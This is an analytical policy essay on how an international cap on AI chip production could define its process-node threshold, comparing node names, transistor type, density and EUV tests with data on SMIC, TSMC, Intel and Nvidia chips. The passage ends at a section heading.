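# Where to draw the process-node line in a cap on AI chip production

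## What a cap with a process-node line does

A cap on AI chip production is a proposed international limit on how many AI chips the world's factories may make in a given period. AI chips are processors specialised for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend series. By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million of them, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, and the computing capacity they added each quarter had been doubling about every nine months. Supporters of a cap want to slow or stop that growth by limiting output at the few factories it depends on.

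A process-node line sets which manufacturing processes a cap on AI chip production covers. Chipmakers sort their processes into generations, or process nodes, with names such as 16nm, 7nm and 5nm, where a smaller number means a newer generation. A cap on only the newest nodes leaves older factories free to make AI chips, though these will be slower and need more power. Extending the cap to older nodes covers those factories too, but it also restricts the production of processors for phones, cars and home routers. No line avoids both problems, so the drafter has to choose how much computing power to leave outside the cap and how much ordinary production to bring inside it.

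### How a fab makes a chip

A fab is a plant that makes chips on wafers, which are thin discs of very pure silicon, typically 300mm across. *How AI Chips Are Made*, an introduction from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the work as a repeated cycle. The fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and shines ultraviolet light on it through a photomask, a kind of stencil for the circuit pattern. It then develops the coating and etches away the exposed material. Hundreds of these steps build the transistors and the metal wiring above them. A different facility usually cuts the finished wafer into rectangular dies, tests them and packages the good ones. For a leading AI chip, the package also holds stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor die.

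Yield is the share of dies that work. A 300mm wafer has room for about sixty dies of the size Nvidia uses for its largest processors, so a yield of 50% gives about thirty usable chips. Defects reduce yield more for large dies than for small ones, because a single defect spoils more silicon.

A process node is one generation of a chip manufacturing process, including the machines, the materials, the order of the steps and the smallest features they reliably produce. The name used to refer to a length on the chip, but no part of a transistor on a 7nm process now measures 7nm, and chipmakers choose the names themselves. In 2021, for example, Intel renamed the coming version of its 10nm process "Intel 7". A treaty that relied on the name alone would let chipmakers decide which processes it covers, so it needs to define the node number in measurable terms.

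A chip designed for one node must be redesigned for another, because designers lay it out using data that the fab supplies for a specific process. IAPS estimates that designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer. If a cap banned production at 5nm, Nvidia would have to redo a 5nm design before a 7nm fab could make it. But chips designed for 7nm already exist, which limits how much this delay protects the cap.

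What separates the newest nodes from the older ones is largely the light. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines for the finest layers use a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5. The finest pattern that a machine can print in one exposure follows a simple rule:

half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect. The factor k reflects how well the rest of the process performs, and cannot fall below 0.25 for a single exposure. In practice, the best DUV machines reach a half-pitch of about 38 nanometres, and standard EUV machines reach about 13.

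Fabs get below the DUV limit by multi-patterning. They split one dense layer across two or more masks and print them in turn, so that the lines of one fall between the lines of another. Each extra pass reduces output by taking machine time and reduces yield by adding a chance of misalignment. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, used only DUV for its first 7nm process, brought in EUV for some layers of a later 7nm-class version in 2019, and used it more widely at 5nm. The Dutch company ASML makes all the EUV machines, and as Epoch AI notes, the United States and several allies control their export. A line at 5nm therefore roughly separates fabs that have EUV from fabs that do not, though some 7nm-class processes also use EUV, and a fab willing to accept lower output and yield can push DUV somewhat further.

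Smaller transistors matter for AI because they let a chip do more computation per unit of area and per watt. If every length in a layout shrinks by 30%, a circuit that multiplies two numbers takes up about half its former area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so a die of the same size can hold about twice as many. The energy a circuit uses each time it switches is roughly C × V², where C is the capacitance of the transistors and wires and V is the supply voltage. Shrinking the parts lowers C, but V has fallen only slowly since the mid-2000s. As a result, energy efficiency has tended to improve more slowly than density, and heat often limits a chip before area does.

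Most makers also switched from flat (planar) transistors to FinFETs at the 16/14nm generation. In a FinFET, the gate wraps around a raised fin, which lets it shut off the current more completely and waste less power. A line at 16nm puts nearly all FinFET production under the cap. A line at 7nm doesn't coincide with a comparable change in machines or transistors, since fabs can make both the 10nm and 7nm generations with DUV and FinFETs.

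The node accounts for only part of a chip's performance, though. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B200, which TSMC makes on a 5nm-class process, does roughly three times as much computation per watt as the A100, which TSMC makes on 7nm. That figure reflects both the finer process and better chip architecture. AI chips in general have also gained from lower-precision arithmetic. Designers can apply some of these architecture and precision improvements on an older node too.

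### Where each line falls

A line at X caps AI chip production on X-class and more advanced processes, and leaves production on older processes uncapped. Each class includes close variants, so TSMC's 4nm processes count as 5nm-class and its 6nm process as 7nm-class.

| Line at | Capped side | Uncapped side | Best uncapped node | AI chip already made on the uncapped side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5nm | 5nm class, 3nm, 2nm | 7nm class and older | 7nm class | Nvidia A100 (7nm) |
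| 7nm | 7nm class and newer | 10/8nm, 16/14/12nm and older | 10/8nm class | Nvidia V100 (12nm) |
| 16nm | 16/14/12nm class and newer | 20nm and older | 20nm | Google's first TPU (28nm) |

The most advanced process left uncapped is a better guide for a drafter than the number in the rule. Anyone who wants to build an AI chip outside the cap will look for that process, and it limits how good the chip can be. A line at 5nm would cover the versions of TSMC's 5nm process used for most AI chips in 2025, but it would leave the 7nm class uncapped. That class includes the A100, and OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 25,000 of them, according to IAPS. A line at 7nm would have capped the A100 but not the V100, of which OpenAI used an estimated 10,000 for GPT-3. A line at 16nm would have capped both.

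Those two models are now several years old, and a cap that held the uncapped side to the hardware of 2020 or 2023 would be severe by present standards. Developers could still train stronger models than they did in those years, because better algorithms and data get more capability out of the same computation. For example, 25,000 A100s would produce a stronger model now than they did then.

The best uncapped node also depends on which fabs exist. A line at 7nm leaves the 10/8nm class uncapped, but if a country's most advanced uncapped fab runs 14nm, its best uncapped node is 14nm, at least until it builds something better. For that country, moving the line from 7nm to 10nm changes nothing at first. Moving it from 7nm to 5nm could change a great deal, because it would uncap the 7nm generation, on which companies already make AI chips in quantity.

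A line at 5nm could leave China's main domestic source of AI chips unrestricted. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, reports that Huawei relies primarily on the Chinese foundry SMIC for its domestically made AI chips, and that SMIC has run tens of thousands of wafers of the main processor die on processes that SemiAnalysis rates at about 7nm and 6nm. If a treaty put both processes in the 7nm class, a 5nm line would restrict TSMC but not SMIC. Huawei's chips made up only about 6% of the 2025 total in Epoch AI's data, but most buyers that year could still get something better. A cap would raise the value of every wafer outside it, and Huawei's share could grow quickly if SMIC had the capacity.

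A ceiling on the quality of each chip does not put a ceiling on the total. The computing capacity that a line leaves uncapped in a year is, for each free process,

wafers per year × working dies per wafer × operations per second per die

added up over all the free processes. The choice of line mostly affects how much computation each wafer yields. The number of wafers depends on how many uncapped fabs there are and how much of their output goes to AI. Someone with chips a third as fast can, in principle, buy three times as many, and pay for it in electricity, floor space and the trouble of connecting them. So a strict-looking line with a lot of capacity behind it could leave more compute free than a looser line with very little.

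### Capping a process or capping AI chips

SemiAnalysis points out that SMIC uses the same process class to make Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip and the Kirin 9000S, a phone processor. How a line at 7nm would affect the phone depends on what the cap counts.

A process-wide cap limits all wafers made on the capped processes, whatever the chips are for. The Kirin and the Ascend would compete for one allowance. Inspection would be fairly simple, because inspectors would count wafers without needing to know what was on them. The drawback is that the cap also restricts every ordinary product made on those processes.

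An AI-chip cap limits only AI chips made on the capped processes. Makers could still produce unlimited phone processors, and much of the burden that an older line puts on civilian chips would disappear. But someone would have to distinguish AI chips from other chips reliably enough that a maker could not relabel one as the other. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests fab inspections that could serve either kind of cap, such as checking that a plant makes no more than a maximum number of chips or that it makes only authorised designs.

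*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) takes two rather different positions on how hard it is to tell AI chips from other chips. Its notes on production say that AI chips are easy to differentiate from others made on the same processes, by their large HBM capacity and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, and that monitoring should have little effect on other products. Its notes on definitions say that no bright line separates AI chips from the rest. The draft agreement deals with this by measuring computing capacity after installation, and requires monitoring for any cluster of AI chips above the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s.

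That solution suits a rule about data centres better than a rule about fabs, because a production cap has to count chips before they are installed. HBM is also less help at the fab, since it joins the processor only at packaging, often in another building. A fab inspector would have to rely on the die's layout, which the photomasks record, and an AI-chip cap would probably need a further check where the chips are packaged. This seems feasible for today's largest AI chips, which look very different from phone processors. It gets harder for chips in between, and a cap would give designers a reason to make more of those.

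Either kind of cap has to apply to wafers wherever they are processed, rather than to particular buildings. SemiAnalysis describes two SMIC fabs joined by an automated overhead track, which lets wafers pass between them as if they were one plant. The US government restricts one of the buildings by name and treats the other as separate.

### What existing proposals say

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that only two include a cap on chip production, while six include tracking of chip production. Where the proposals set numerical thresholds, they use units of computation or computing speed, not process nodes.

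*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), the "Pause Button" paper, proposes that governments allocate production quotas to their chipmakers under an international agreement and license production above set thresholds. It compares this system with the annual quotas that the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets for controlled substances, and with OPEC's coordination of oil output. Chipmakers would log each batch of wafers in a tamper-proof record, and inspectors would check the records against factory output and shipping data.

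The quotas proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues apply to "high-performance AI chips", which authorities would define by computing density, memory bandwidth or scores on machine-learning benchmarks. This is an AI-chip cap with no node line. Its advantage is that a high-performance chip counts wherever it is made, so producers can't avoid the cap by using an older fab. But they could make any number of chips just under the performance threshold, and the regulator would have to assess every design, where a node line might let it check a fab's equipment instead. The paper's examples of quota-setters are the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the EU. China is not on the list, and a quota that left out the Chinese chipmaker SMIC would have much the same gap as a line at 5nm.

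The other proposal with a cap, the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), does contain a node line. MIRI is a research group that favours a halt to the development of superintelligent AI. Article II of the agreement defines "advanced computer chips" as those made on processes at least as advanced as 28nm, and defines AI chips as a subset of them. Read strictly, this means an AI processor made on 40nm would not count as an AI chip.

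The draft mainly uses these definitions for monitoring. Under Article VI, inspectors follow new AI chips from fabrication, including HBM fabrication, through testing, packaging and sale until they are installed in a declared facility. AI chip production stops at any plant that cannot be monitored. The article also lets the agreement's Executive Council limit the number of AI chips made each year. The Council would act by consensus and initially have only the United States and China as members, so a cap would need both countries' consent. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the 28nm definition but no yearly limit.

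In the notes to their article, Scher and colleagues describe a complete ban on new AI chips as a fallback if monitoring production and preventing smuggling prove infeasible. They prefer to let production continue under supervision because of the benefits the chips would bring. They also point out that a ban would still require inspections to confirm that fabs had closed or were making only other kinds of chip.

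Neither proposal sets the boundary of its cap at 5nm, 7nm or 16nm. The draft agreement comes closest, with a line at 28nm, an older node than all three. The line can be that old because the agreement doesn't limit production of ordinary chips. In the website version, member states may trade non-AI advanced chips freely among themselves and need authorisation only for sales to outsiders. A cap on all chips made at 28nm or a more advanced node would be far more restrictive. US policy writers generally class 28nm as "legacy". Gao, Yockey and Chertouh (2025), for example, define legacy chips as those on nodes of 28nm or larger, so their memo would treat a 28nm fab as legacy while the draft agreement would treat it as advanced.

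## Defining the line so that it can be enforced

Chipmakers' names for their nodes are too loose for a treaty, but they once matched something an inspector could measure. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2020 Edition Executive Summary* (2020), an industry forecast, describes how the names lost that connection. Until the late 1990s, the length of a transistor's gate and half the spacing between the tightest wires were about the same, and nodes were named for that figure. Each generation cut both to about 70% of their former size. Then gates began to shrink faster than wires. Some companies averaged the two figures, some used the gate alone, and eventually makers just multiplied the previous name by 0.7. IEEE puts the "5nm" products of 2020 at 18nm under the original rule.

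### Comparing processes by measurement

Engineers compare processes by a few lengths that they can read off a chip. Gate pitch is the distance from one transistor gate to the next, and metal pitch is the distance from one wire to the next in a given layer. Transistor density, the number of transistors per square millimetre, combines the gate pitch with the height of a standard cell, the fixed-height block from which designers build logic. Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* explains the usual formula, which Mark Bohr of Intel promoted. It takes a weighted average of two common circuits, a simple NAND gate with 4 transistors and a flip-flop with about 32:

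density = 0.6 × (4 ÷ NAND area) + 0.4 × (32 ÷ flip-flop area)

In SMIC's N+3 process, for example, cells are 228nm tall and gates are 57nm apart. A NAND gate is three gate pitches wide, so its four transistors occupy 228 × 171nm, a density of 103 million transistors per square millimetre. A flip-flop is nineteen pitches wide and has a density of 130 million. The weighted average is 113 million, which matches the figure in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a SemiAnalysis teardown of the Huawei phone chip that SMIC makes on N+3.

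The table gives the density of each process's most compact cells. The densities come from Angstronomics and from Ahmad and Wagner, except for TSMC's N4, which comes from WikiChip, a chip reference site. The pitches come from the same three sources, plus WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC 7nm HD and HP Cells, 2nd Gen 7nm* for TSMC's older processes, WikiChip and Siliconics for Samsung's 7nm and 10nm, and TechPowerUp for Intel's 10nm.

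| Process | Density (million transistors per mm²) | Gate pitch (nm) | Tightest metal pitch (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC 16nm | – | 90 | 64 |
| Samsung 10nm | – | 68 | 48 |
| TSMC 10nm | – | 66 | 42 |
| SMIC N+2 | 78–93 | 63 | 40 |
| TSMC 7nm (N7) | 91 | 57 | 40 |
| Samsung 7nm | – | 54 | 36 |
| Intel 10nm, later Intel 7 | 100 | 54 | 36 |
| TSMC 6nm (N6) | 108 | 57 | 40 |
| SMIC N+3 | 113 | 57 | 32.5 |
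| Intel 4 | 123 | 50 | 30 |
| Samsung 4nm | 137 | 54–57 | 32 |
| TSMC 5nm (N5) | 138 | 51 | 28 |
| TSMC 4nm (N4) | 144 | 51 | 28 |

Intel's 10nm process is about 10% denser than TSMC's 7nm. If a cap had covered processes named 7nm or below, Intel's process would have been exempt until Intel renamed it Intel 7, and capped afterwards. In the same renaming, Intel's planned 7nm process became Intel 4, which is a third denser than TSMC's 7nm. Both new names are arguably fairer than the old ones.

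SMIC's process names don't contain a node number. SemiAnalysis identified N+1 as a 7nm process in 2022, and heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* repeats a common description of N+2 as a close copy of TSMC's N7, though its gates are about 10% further apart. The table's range for N+2 is estimated from its cell height and gate pitch, and depends on whether the process leaves one or two dummy gates between neighbouring cells. Observers spent months guessing whether N+3 was a 5nm process, a 6nm process or an improved N+2, until TechInsights measured a chip, according to its *SMIC N+3 Confirmed*. SemiAnalysis has given N+3 two different labels. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) rated it at about 6nm, while Ahmad and Wagner call it SMIC's third-generation 7nm process.

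Makers' density claims are not a safe substitute for their node names. TSMC announced that 5nm would be about 1.8 times as dense as 7nm, and analysts used this ratio to calculate 171 million transistors per square millimetre. Angstronomics measured cells in an Apple chip and got 138 million. TSMC had based its ratio on the layout of one processor core, a reasonable method that measures a different quantity. Independent calculations from measured lengths agree much better. For Intel's 10nm, Angstronomics gets 100.3 million and WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2017 + ISSCC 2018* gives about 103 million, while Intel itself reported 100.8 million.

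### Assigning the in-between processes

Several processes are refinements of an older one, and a drafter can usually class them with it. TSMC's 12nm keeps most of the dimensions of its 16nm and adds shorter cells, so it belongs with 16nm. TSMC's 6nm has the same gate pitch as its 7nm and is 19% denser, mainly because it leaves one dummy gate between cells instead of two. Its 4nm is only about 4% denser than its 5nm. A rule that a refined process stays in the older one's class if it keeps the same pitches would settle all of these cases.

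That rule doesn't settle every process with such a name. A drafter has to classify Intel 4 and Samsung's 4nm by measurement because they have their own dimensions. Both are much denser than the 7nm class, so they go with 5nm.

The 10nm name covers two quite different groups. TSMC treated its 10nm as a short-lived stepping stone to 7nm, and Samsung refined its own 10nm into an 8nm process. Intel's 10nm belongs a generation later. SemiWiki's *Leading Edge Logic* (2018) offers a way to put all of them on one scale. It fitted a curve to the named nodes and densities of four manufacturers:

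equivalent node in nm = 184 × density^−0.706

On this scale, the 10nm and 8nm processes of TSMC and Samsung come out between 10 and 11, or roughly 55 to 60 million transistors per square millimetre. Intel's 10nm process comes out at about 7, so a line at 7nm would cap it and leave the TSMC and Samsung processes uncapped. The curve is only a fit to 2018 naming habits, so it's more useful for sorting existing processes than as a legal definition.

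The remaining awkward cases are at 20nm and 22nm, where the number alone doesn't show the type of transistor. Intel introduced FinFETs at 22nm, while TSMC's 20nm and 22nm processes are planar. These processes also fall between the two main US definitions.

### The two US definitions

The US government has already written a line of this kind into law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms*, part of the US export-control regulations, classes logic chips as "advanced-node" if they either use "a non-planar transistor architecture" or come from a "technology node" of "16/14 nanometers or less". The definition supports controls on equipment that China could use to make such chips. The controls' stated aim, in the Bureau's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), is to hold back China's military modernisation and its capacity for human rights abuses. The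 16/14nm threshold also partly determines which chips fall under a separate test based on a count of 30 billion transistors.

The regulation defines "technology node" by referring to a "Node Range" figure in the 2016 edition of the IEEE roadmap. The 2020 edition has a row with the same title, and IEEE comments there that the industry's labels, on which the numerical half of the US test depends, have lost any connection to reality. In practice, nearly every logic process at 16/14nm or below is non-planar, so the transistor half of the test covers it anyway.

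The other definition comes from the CHIPS Act of 2022, which pays companies to build chip plants in the United States. Companies that take the money agree not to substantially expand advanced production in China for ten years, and the act treats older, "legacy" chips more leniently. eCFR's *Legacy semiconductor*, the text of the implementing rule, covers logic chips of the "28-nanometer generation or older", which it defines as a gate length of 28nm or more in a planar transistor. It excludes FinFETs and other post-planar designs, whatever their node number, as well as chips with advanced 3D packaging.

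A planar chip made at 20nm or 22nm can therefore be neither advanced under one law nor legacy under the other. This does no great harm in the United States, because the two laws serve different purposes. A cap, however, must place every process on one side of the line or the other. A drafter setting the line at 16nm could use the export-control test almost unchanged. That would leave TSMC's 20nm process uncapped and put Intel's older 22nm FinFET process under the cap. The MIRI draft's 28nm definition would cover both. Neither US definition can be adapted to a line at 7nm or 5nm by changing the number, because the transistor test, the most dependable part of each definition, does not distinguish between 14nm, 7nm and 5nm FinFETs.

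### Four ways to write the line

A line defined by process name is the easiest to check but also the easiest to evade. An inspector would compare the process name in the fab's customer documents and design kits with a list in the treaty. Patel and colleagues report that when US controls threatened CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, the company changed its node's name from 17nm or 18.5nm to 19nm. A treaty body could list existing processes by name and require makers to declare new ones, but there would be a new argument over which side of the line each one belongs on.

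An inspector can check a line based on transistor type with a chip and an electron microscope. A laboratory cuts a thin slice across the transistors, and a FinFET's raised fins are clearly visible. A maker would find them very hard to disguise. But a determined fab could avoid the line by staying planar, using a thin layer of silicon on top of an insulator to control leakage. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2020 Update More Moore* (2020) describes ways to keep such transistors under control at gate lengths down to about 10nm. That is a good reason to back up the transistor test with a numerical limit, as the US rule does.

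Measurement is the only one of the four methods that can separate 7nm from 5nm with any precision, but the drafter first has to decide what to measure. SemiWiki recounts that many analysts turned to gate pitch multiplied by the tightest metal pitch once node names became unreliable. But SMIC's N+3 has one very tight wiring layer, at 32.5nm, and looser ones above it. The tightest layer gives a product within about 7% of Samsung's 4nm, while the layer that carries signals between cells, at 40nm, gives the same product as TSMC's 6nm. N+3's tightest layer is also tighter than the 36nm that Intel has shipped on 18A, a much newer process. Density is a better basis because it reflects the whole cell.

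A density rule has a loophole because the same process can produce both sparse and dense chips. TSMC's 5nm process offers taller cells for high speed, and Angstronomics calculates their density at 92 million transistors per square millimetre, about the same as the compact cells on 7nm. It adds that this is close to the average density of Nvidia's H100. An inspector who measured only finished AI chips could easily mistake a 5nm process for a 7nm one. The rule should therefore apply to the densest cells the process allows, even if no chip on sale uses them.

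A teardown alone is not enough to find the densest cells. The fab's design rules set out the smallest dimensions it offers customers, while its masks and process records show what it prints. Inspectors would need both the masks and the records. On N+3, Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC prints the fin layer at a pitch of 128nm, then uses two rounds of coating and etching to turn each printed line into four fins about 32nm apart. A mask for that layer would look like part of a much older process, but the extra steps would appear in the process records unless the fab falsified those records.

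Inspectors can use teardowns to check the records. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* reconstructs the N+3 manufacturing sequence from a finished chip, without SMIC's cooperation. But a laboratory can only test the chips it gets, and a fab could hand over samples from an older line, so inspectors would have to choose wafers themselves or buy products on the open market. Single measurements also vary. Ahmad and Wagner found a wire pitch of about 43nm in one layer of TSMC's 6nm where they expected 40nm, probably because the wires in that area were sparse.

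The treaty would also have to specify the method of calculation. CXMT's memory process fell under the 2022 US controls because its half-pitch was 18nm. The 2023 US rules changed how half-pitch is calculated, and Patel and colleagues report that this took the process out of the controls without any change in the fab. The current US definition relies on cell area and memory density instead. If a treaty left the formula to a later technical committee, member states could move the line by changing the calculation.

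The last option is to define the line by the equipment in the fab, which would let inspectors act before a chip exists. EUV machines are very large, and an inspector could compare ASML's delivery records with the machines on the floor. But an EUV test would misplace some processes near a line at 5nm. TSMC uses EUV for its 6nm process, and SMIC reaches a slightly higher density without it.

Older equipment is harder to classify because many of the same machines serve both old and new processes. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) notes that the US government added controls on some of these "node-agnostic" tools in 2024 and has had trouble inspecting licensed users in China. Patel and colleagues describe how a company can have tools delivered to a warehouse and later install them in any fab. Serial numbers and regular inventories would make this riskier,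 but they wouldn't show which processes a machine had run.

### One process under all four tests

N+3, China's most advanced process, is the most important borderline case today. For a density rule, a reasonable threshold for a line at 5nm is 120 million transistors per square millimetre, which separates N+3 from Intel 4. For a line at 7nm, about 70 million would separate SMIC's N+2 from Samsung's 8nm. With those thresholds, the tests give these results:

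| How the treaty defines the line | Line at 5nm | Line at 7nm | Line at 16nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Disputed, but SMIC could declare 6nm or 7nm and stay uncapped | Capped, unless SMIC declares an older node | Capped under any plausible name |
| Transistor type | Cannot decide | Cannot decide | Capped |
| Density of the densest cells | Uncapped | Capped | Capped |
| EUV in the fab | Uncapped | Cannot decide, since 7nm does not require EUV | Cannot decide |

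The density result seems the fairest. N+3 is 5% denser than TSMC's 6nm and 18% less dense than TSMC's 5nm, and TechInsights also found it well short of commercial 5nm processes. Density somewhat overstates how good N+3 is, since Ahmad and Wagner judge it to be more expensive and less mature than TSMC's 6nm. An EUV rule gives a stranger result, because it would cap TSMC's 6nm but not the slightly denser N+3.

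SMIC's next process would widen the gap between the density and EUV rules, because only the density rule would cap it. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that this process, N+4, could reach 138 million transistors per square millimetre without EUV, equal to TSMC's 5nm, though it would be difficult and expensive to make.

The US combination of transistor type and number is probably good enough for a line at 16nm. A line at 7nm or 5nm needs a density threshold. It also needs teardowns to check the fab's records, and tool inventories to help inspectors decide where to look. The 5nm threshold would have little room for error, because N+3 and Intel 4 are only 8% apart in density, and SMIC could make N+3 another 5% denser and still be under the limit.

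## Measuring the AI compute from one wafer at each node

A density threshold determines which processes a cap covers. Fabs can still make AI chips on the other processes, and density alone is a poor guide to how much AI compute they can get from each wafer, because AI chips on neighbouring nodes differ in much more than transistor size. The most direct evidence is the performance of the AI chips that companies have sold at each node.

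### Chips sold at each generation

Nvidia is the easiest company to follow, since it has sold a large data-centre processor on almost every generation from 28nm onwards.

| Chip | Process | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | Die area (mm²) | Transistors (billions) | Rated power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X (2012) | TSMC 28nm | 3.9 | 552 | 7.1 | 235 |
| P100 (2016) | TSMC 16nm | 21 | 610 | 15.3 | 300 |
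| V100 (2017) | TSMC 12nm | 125 | 815 | 21.1 | 300 |
| A40 (2020) | Samsung 8nm | 150 | 628 | 28.3 | 300 |
| A100 (2020) | TSMC 7nm | 312 | 826 | 54.2 | 400 |
| H100 (2022) | TSMC 4N (5nm class) | 990 | 814 | 80 | 700 |

The speeds of the two oldest chips come from Dally's *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024), a talk by Nvidia's chief scientist, and their areas and power come from AnandTech's *NVIDIA Volta Unveiled*. The V100's speed and power come from Nvidia's datasheet (2019), and its area from Larkin's *NVIDIA Volta Architecture* (2018). The A100 figures are Nvidia's own. The H100's power comes from HotHardware's *NVIDIA Launches Hopper H100, World's Largest AI And Compute Accelerator*, and its area from Wccftech. The A40 row uses its published specifications.

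Nvidia's H100 datasheet lists 1,979 trillion operations per second, twice the figure in the table. The higher number applies when half the values in one of the matrices are zeros, which the chip can skip. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) uses the rate without skipping, about 990 trillion, and a treaty that counts compute should specify the same rate.

The 28nm row makes the newer nodes' advantage look larger than it is, because the K20X handled 16-bit numbers no faster than 32-bit ones and Nvidia designed it before AI was a large market. Google's first TPU, also on 28nm, reached 92 trillion operations per second, though only with 8-bit integers and only for running models that had been trained on other hardware.

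### From a chip to a wafer

One H100-equivalent is 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The yield of a wafer in these units is

H100-equivalents per wafer = gross dies × yield × (operations per second per chip ÷ 990 trillion)

Gross dies are all the complete dies that fit on the wafer, working or not. For a 300mm wafer and a die of area A in square millimetres, a common approximation is

gross dies = (π × 150² ÷ A) − (π × 300 ÷ √(2A))

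The first term divides the wafer's area by the area of one die, and the second subtracts the partial dies around the edge. For the A100, this gives 85.6 − 23.2, or about 62 dies. If 70% of the dies work, the wafer supplies 43 chips, each worth 312 ÷ 990 of an H100, for a total of about 14 H100-equivalents.

The next table shows the same calculation for each chip at four yields. It uses 62 gross dies per wafer for the V100, A100 and H100, 86 for the A40, 89 for the P100 and 100 for the K20X.

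| Chip | 30% yield | 50% yield | 70% yield | 90% yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X (28nm) | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| P100 (16nm) | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| V100 (12nm) | 2.3 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| A40 (8nm) | 3.9 | 6.5 | 9.1 | 12 |
| A100 (7nm) | 5.9 | 9.8 | 14 | 18 |
| H100 (5nm class) | 19 | 31 | 43 | 56 |

At equal yields, a wafer of H100s (5nm) supplies about three times as much compute as a wafer of A100s (7nm) and eight times as much as a wafer of V100s (12nm). But yields are rarely equal, and a 7nm fab with a 30% yield gets 5.9 H100-equivalents from a wafer, hardly more than the 5.5 that a 12nm fab gets at 70%. This matters for a country that makes 7nm chips without EUV, because multi-patterning lowers its yields. Yield differences are less likely to close the gap between 7nm and 5nm, since an H100 wafer at 30% yield still supplies slightly more compute than an A100 wafer at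 90%.

A simple model gives the size of the yield penalty for large dies. If defects land at random and one defect kills a die, then

yield = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 44% of 820mm² dies work, compared with 66% of dies half that size. A fab with a poor process can therefore get more working silicon by making smaller dies and connecting more of them.

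Chipmakers also salvage dies with defects. The V100's die has 84 processor blocks, but Nvidia sold it with 80 switched on to raise yields, according to The Next Platform's *Nvidia's Tesla Volta GPU Is The Beast Of The Datacenter*. A die with a defect in one block could still be sold as a full-price V100. The yield in the formula should therefore be the share of dies that reach the advertised speed after salvage, which can be well above the share with no defects. Fabs keep both figures secret, so outsiders have to work with a range.

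### Energy per operation and the power for a matching cluster

The extra electricity that a cluster of older chips needs depends on the energy used per operation, which is a chip's rated power divided by its operations per second. At 700 watts and 990 trillion operations per second, the H100 uses 0.71 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a consistent figure of 1.4 trillion operations per second per watt.

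According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 AI chips and a power requirement of about 300 megawatts. That is about 1,500 watts per chip, including servers, networking and cooling. The table compares the older chips by showing what it would take to match Colossus with each one. It assumes that all of Colossus's chips are equal to H100s, that yields are 70%, and that the site's other power use rises in proportion to chip power.

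| Chip | Energy per operation (pJ) | Chips needed | Wafers needed | Site power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (5nm class) | 0.71 | 200,000 | 4,600 | 300 |
| A100 (7nm) | 1.3 | 630,000 | 15,000 | 540 |
| A40 (8nm) | 2.0 | 1.3 million | 22,000 | 850 |
| V100 (12nm) | 2.4 | 1.6 million | 36,000 | 1,000 |
| P100 (16nm) | 14 | 9.3 million | 150,000 | 6,000 |
| K20X (28nm) | 60 | 50 million | 720,000 | 25,000 |

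A determined government could find a gigawatt for a V100-class cluster. A K20X cluster would need 25 gigawatts, a sizeable part of the power capacity of all the world's AI data centres, which Epoch AI estimates was tens of gigawatts in late 2025. Companies had already surpassed a cluster of that capability.

A chip's rated power depends on its chosen operating speed as well as on the silicon, because a slower chip can run at a lower voltage, which saves energy. Nvidia advertised an efficiency mode in which the V100 kept up to 80% of its performance at half the power. At best, the V100 would then use 1.5 picojoules per operation, close to the A100 at full speed. A builder with plenty of 12nm wafers but too little electricity could use 25% more chips in this mode to match the original performance and save more than a third of the power. Owners of newer chips can also slow them down, but they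 have less reason to when those chips are scarce.

The energy figures also assume that the chip calculates at its full rate, but in some work it runs far below that. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) measured an Nvidia B300 generating text with a model of 1.7 billion parameters. With one user, it used 994 millijoules per token (roughly a word or part of one), while they put the energy of the arithmetic alone at 0.89 millijoules. With sixteen users, it used 347 millijoules per token, still almost 400 times the energy of the arithmetic. They work for a start-up that is designing a rival chip, and a small model with few users is an unfavourable case for a large GPU. But the main causes they identify, software overhead and fetching data from memory, have little to do with the logic node. A 12nm processor can also use high-bandwidth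 memory, so its disadvantage in such work is probably smaller than the table suggests.

### How much of the difference is due to the node

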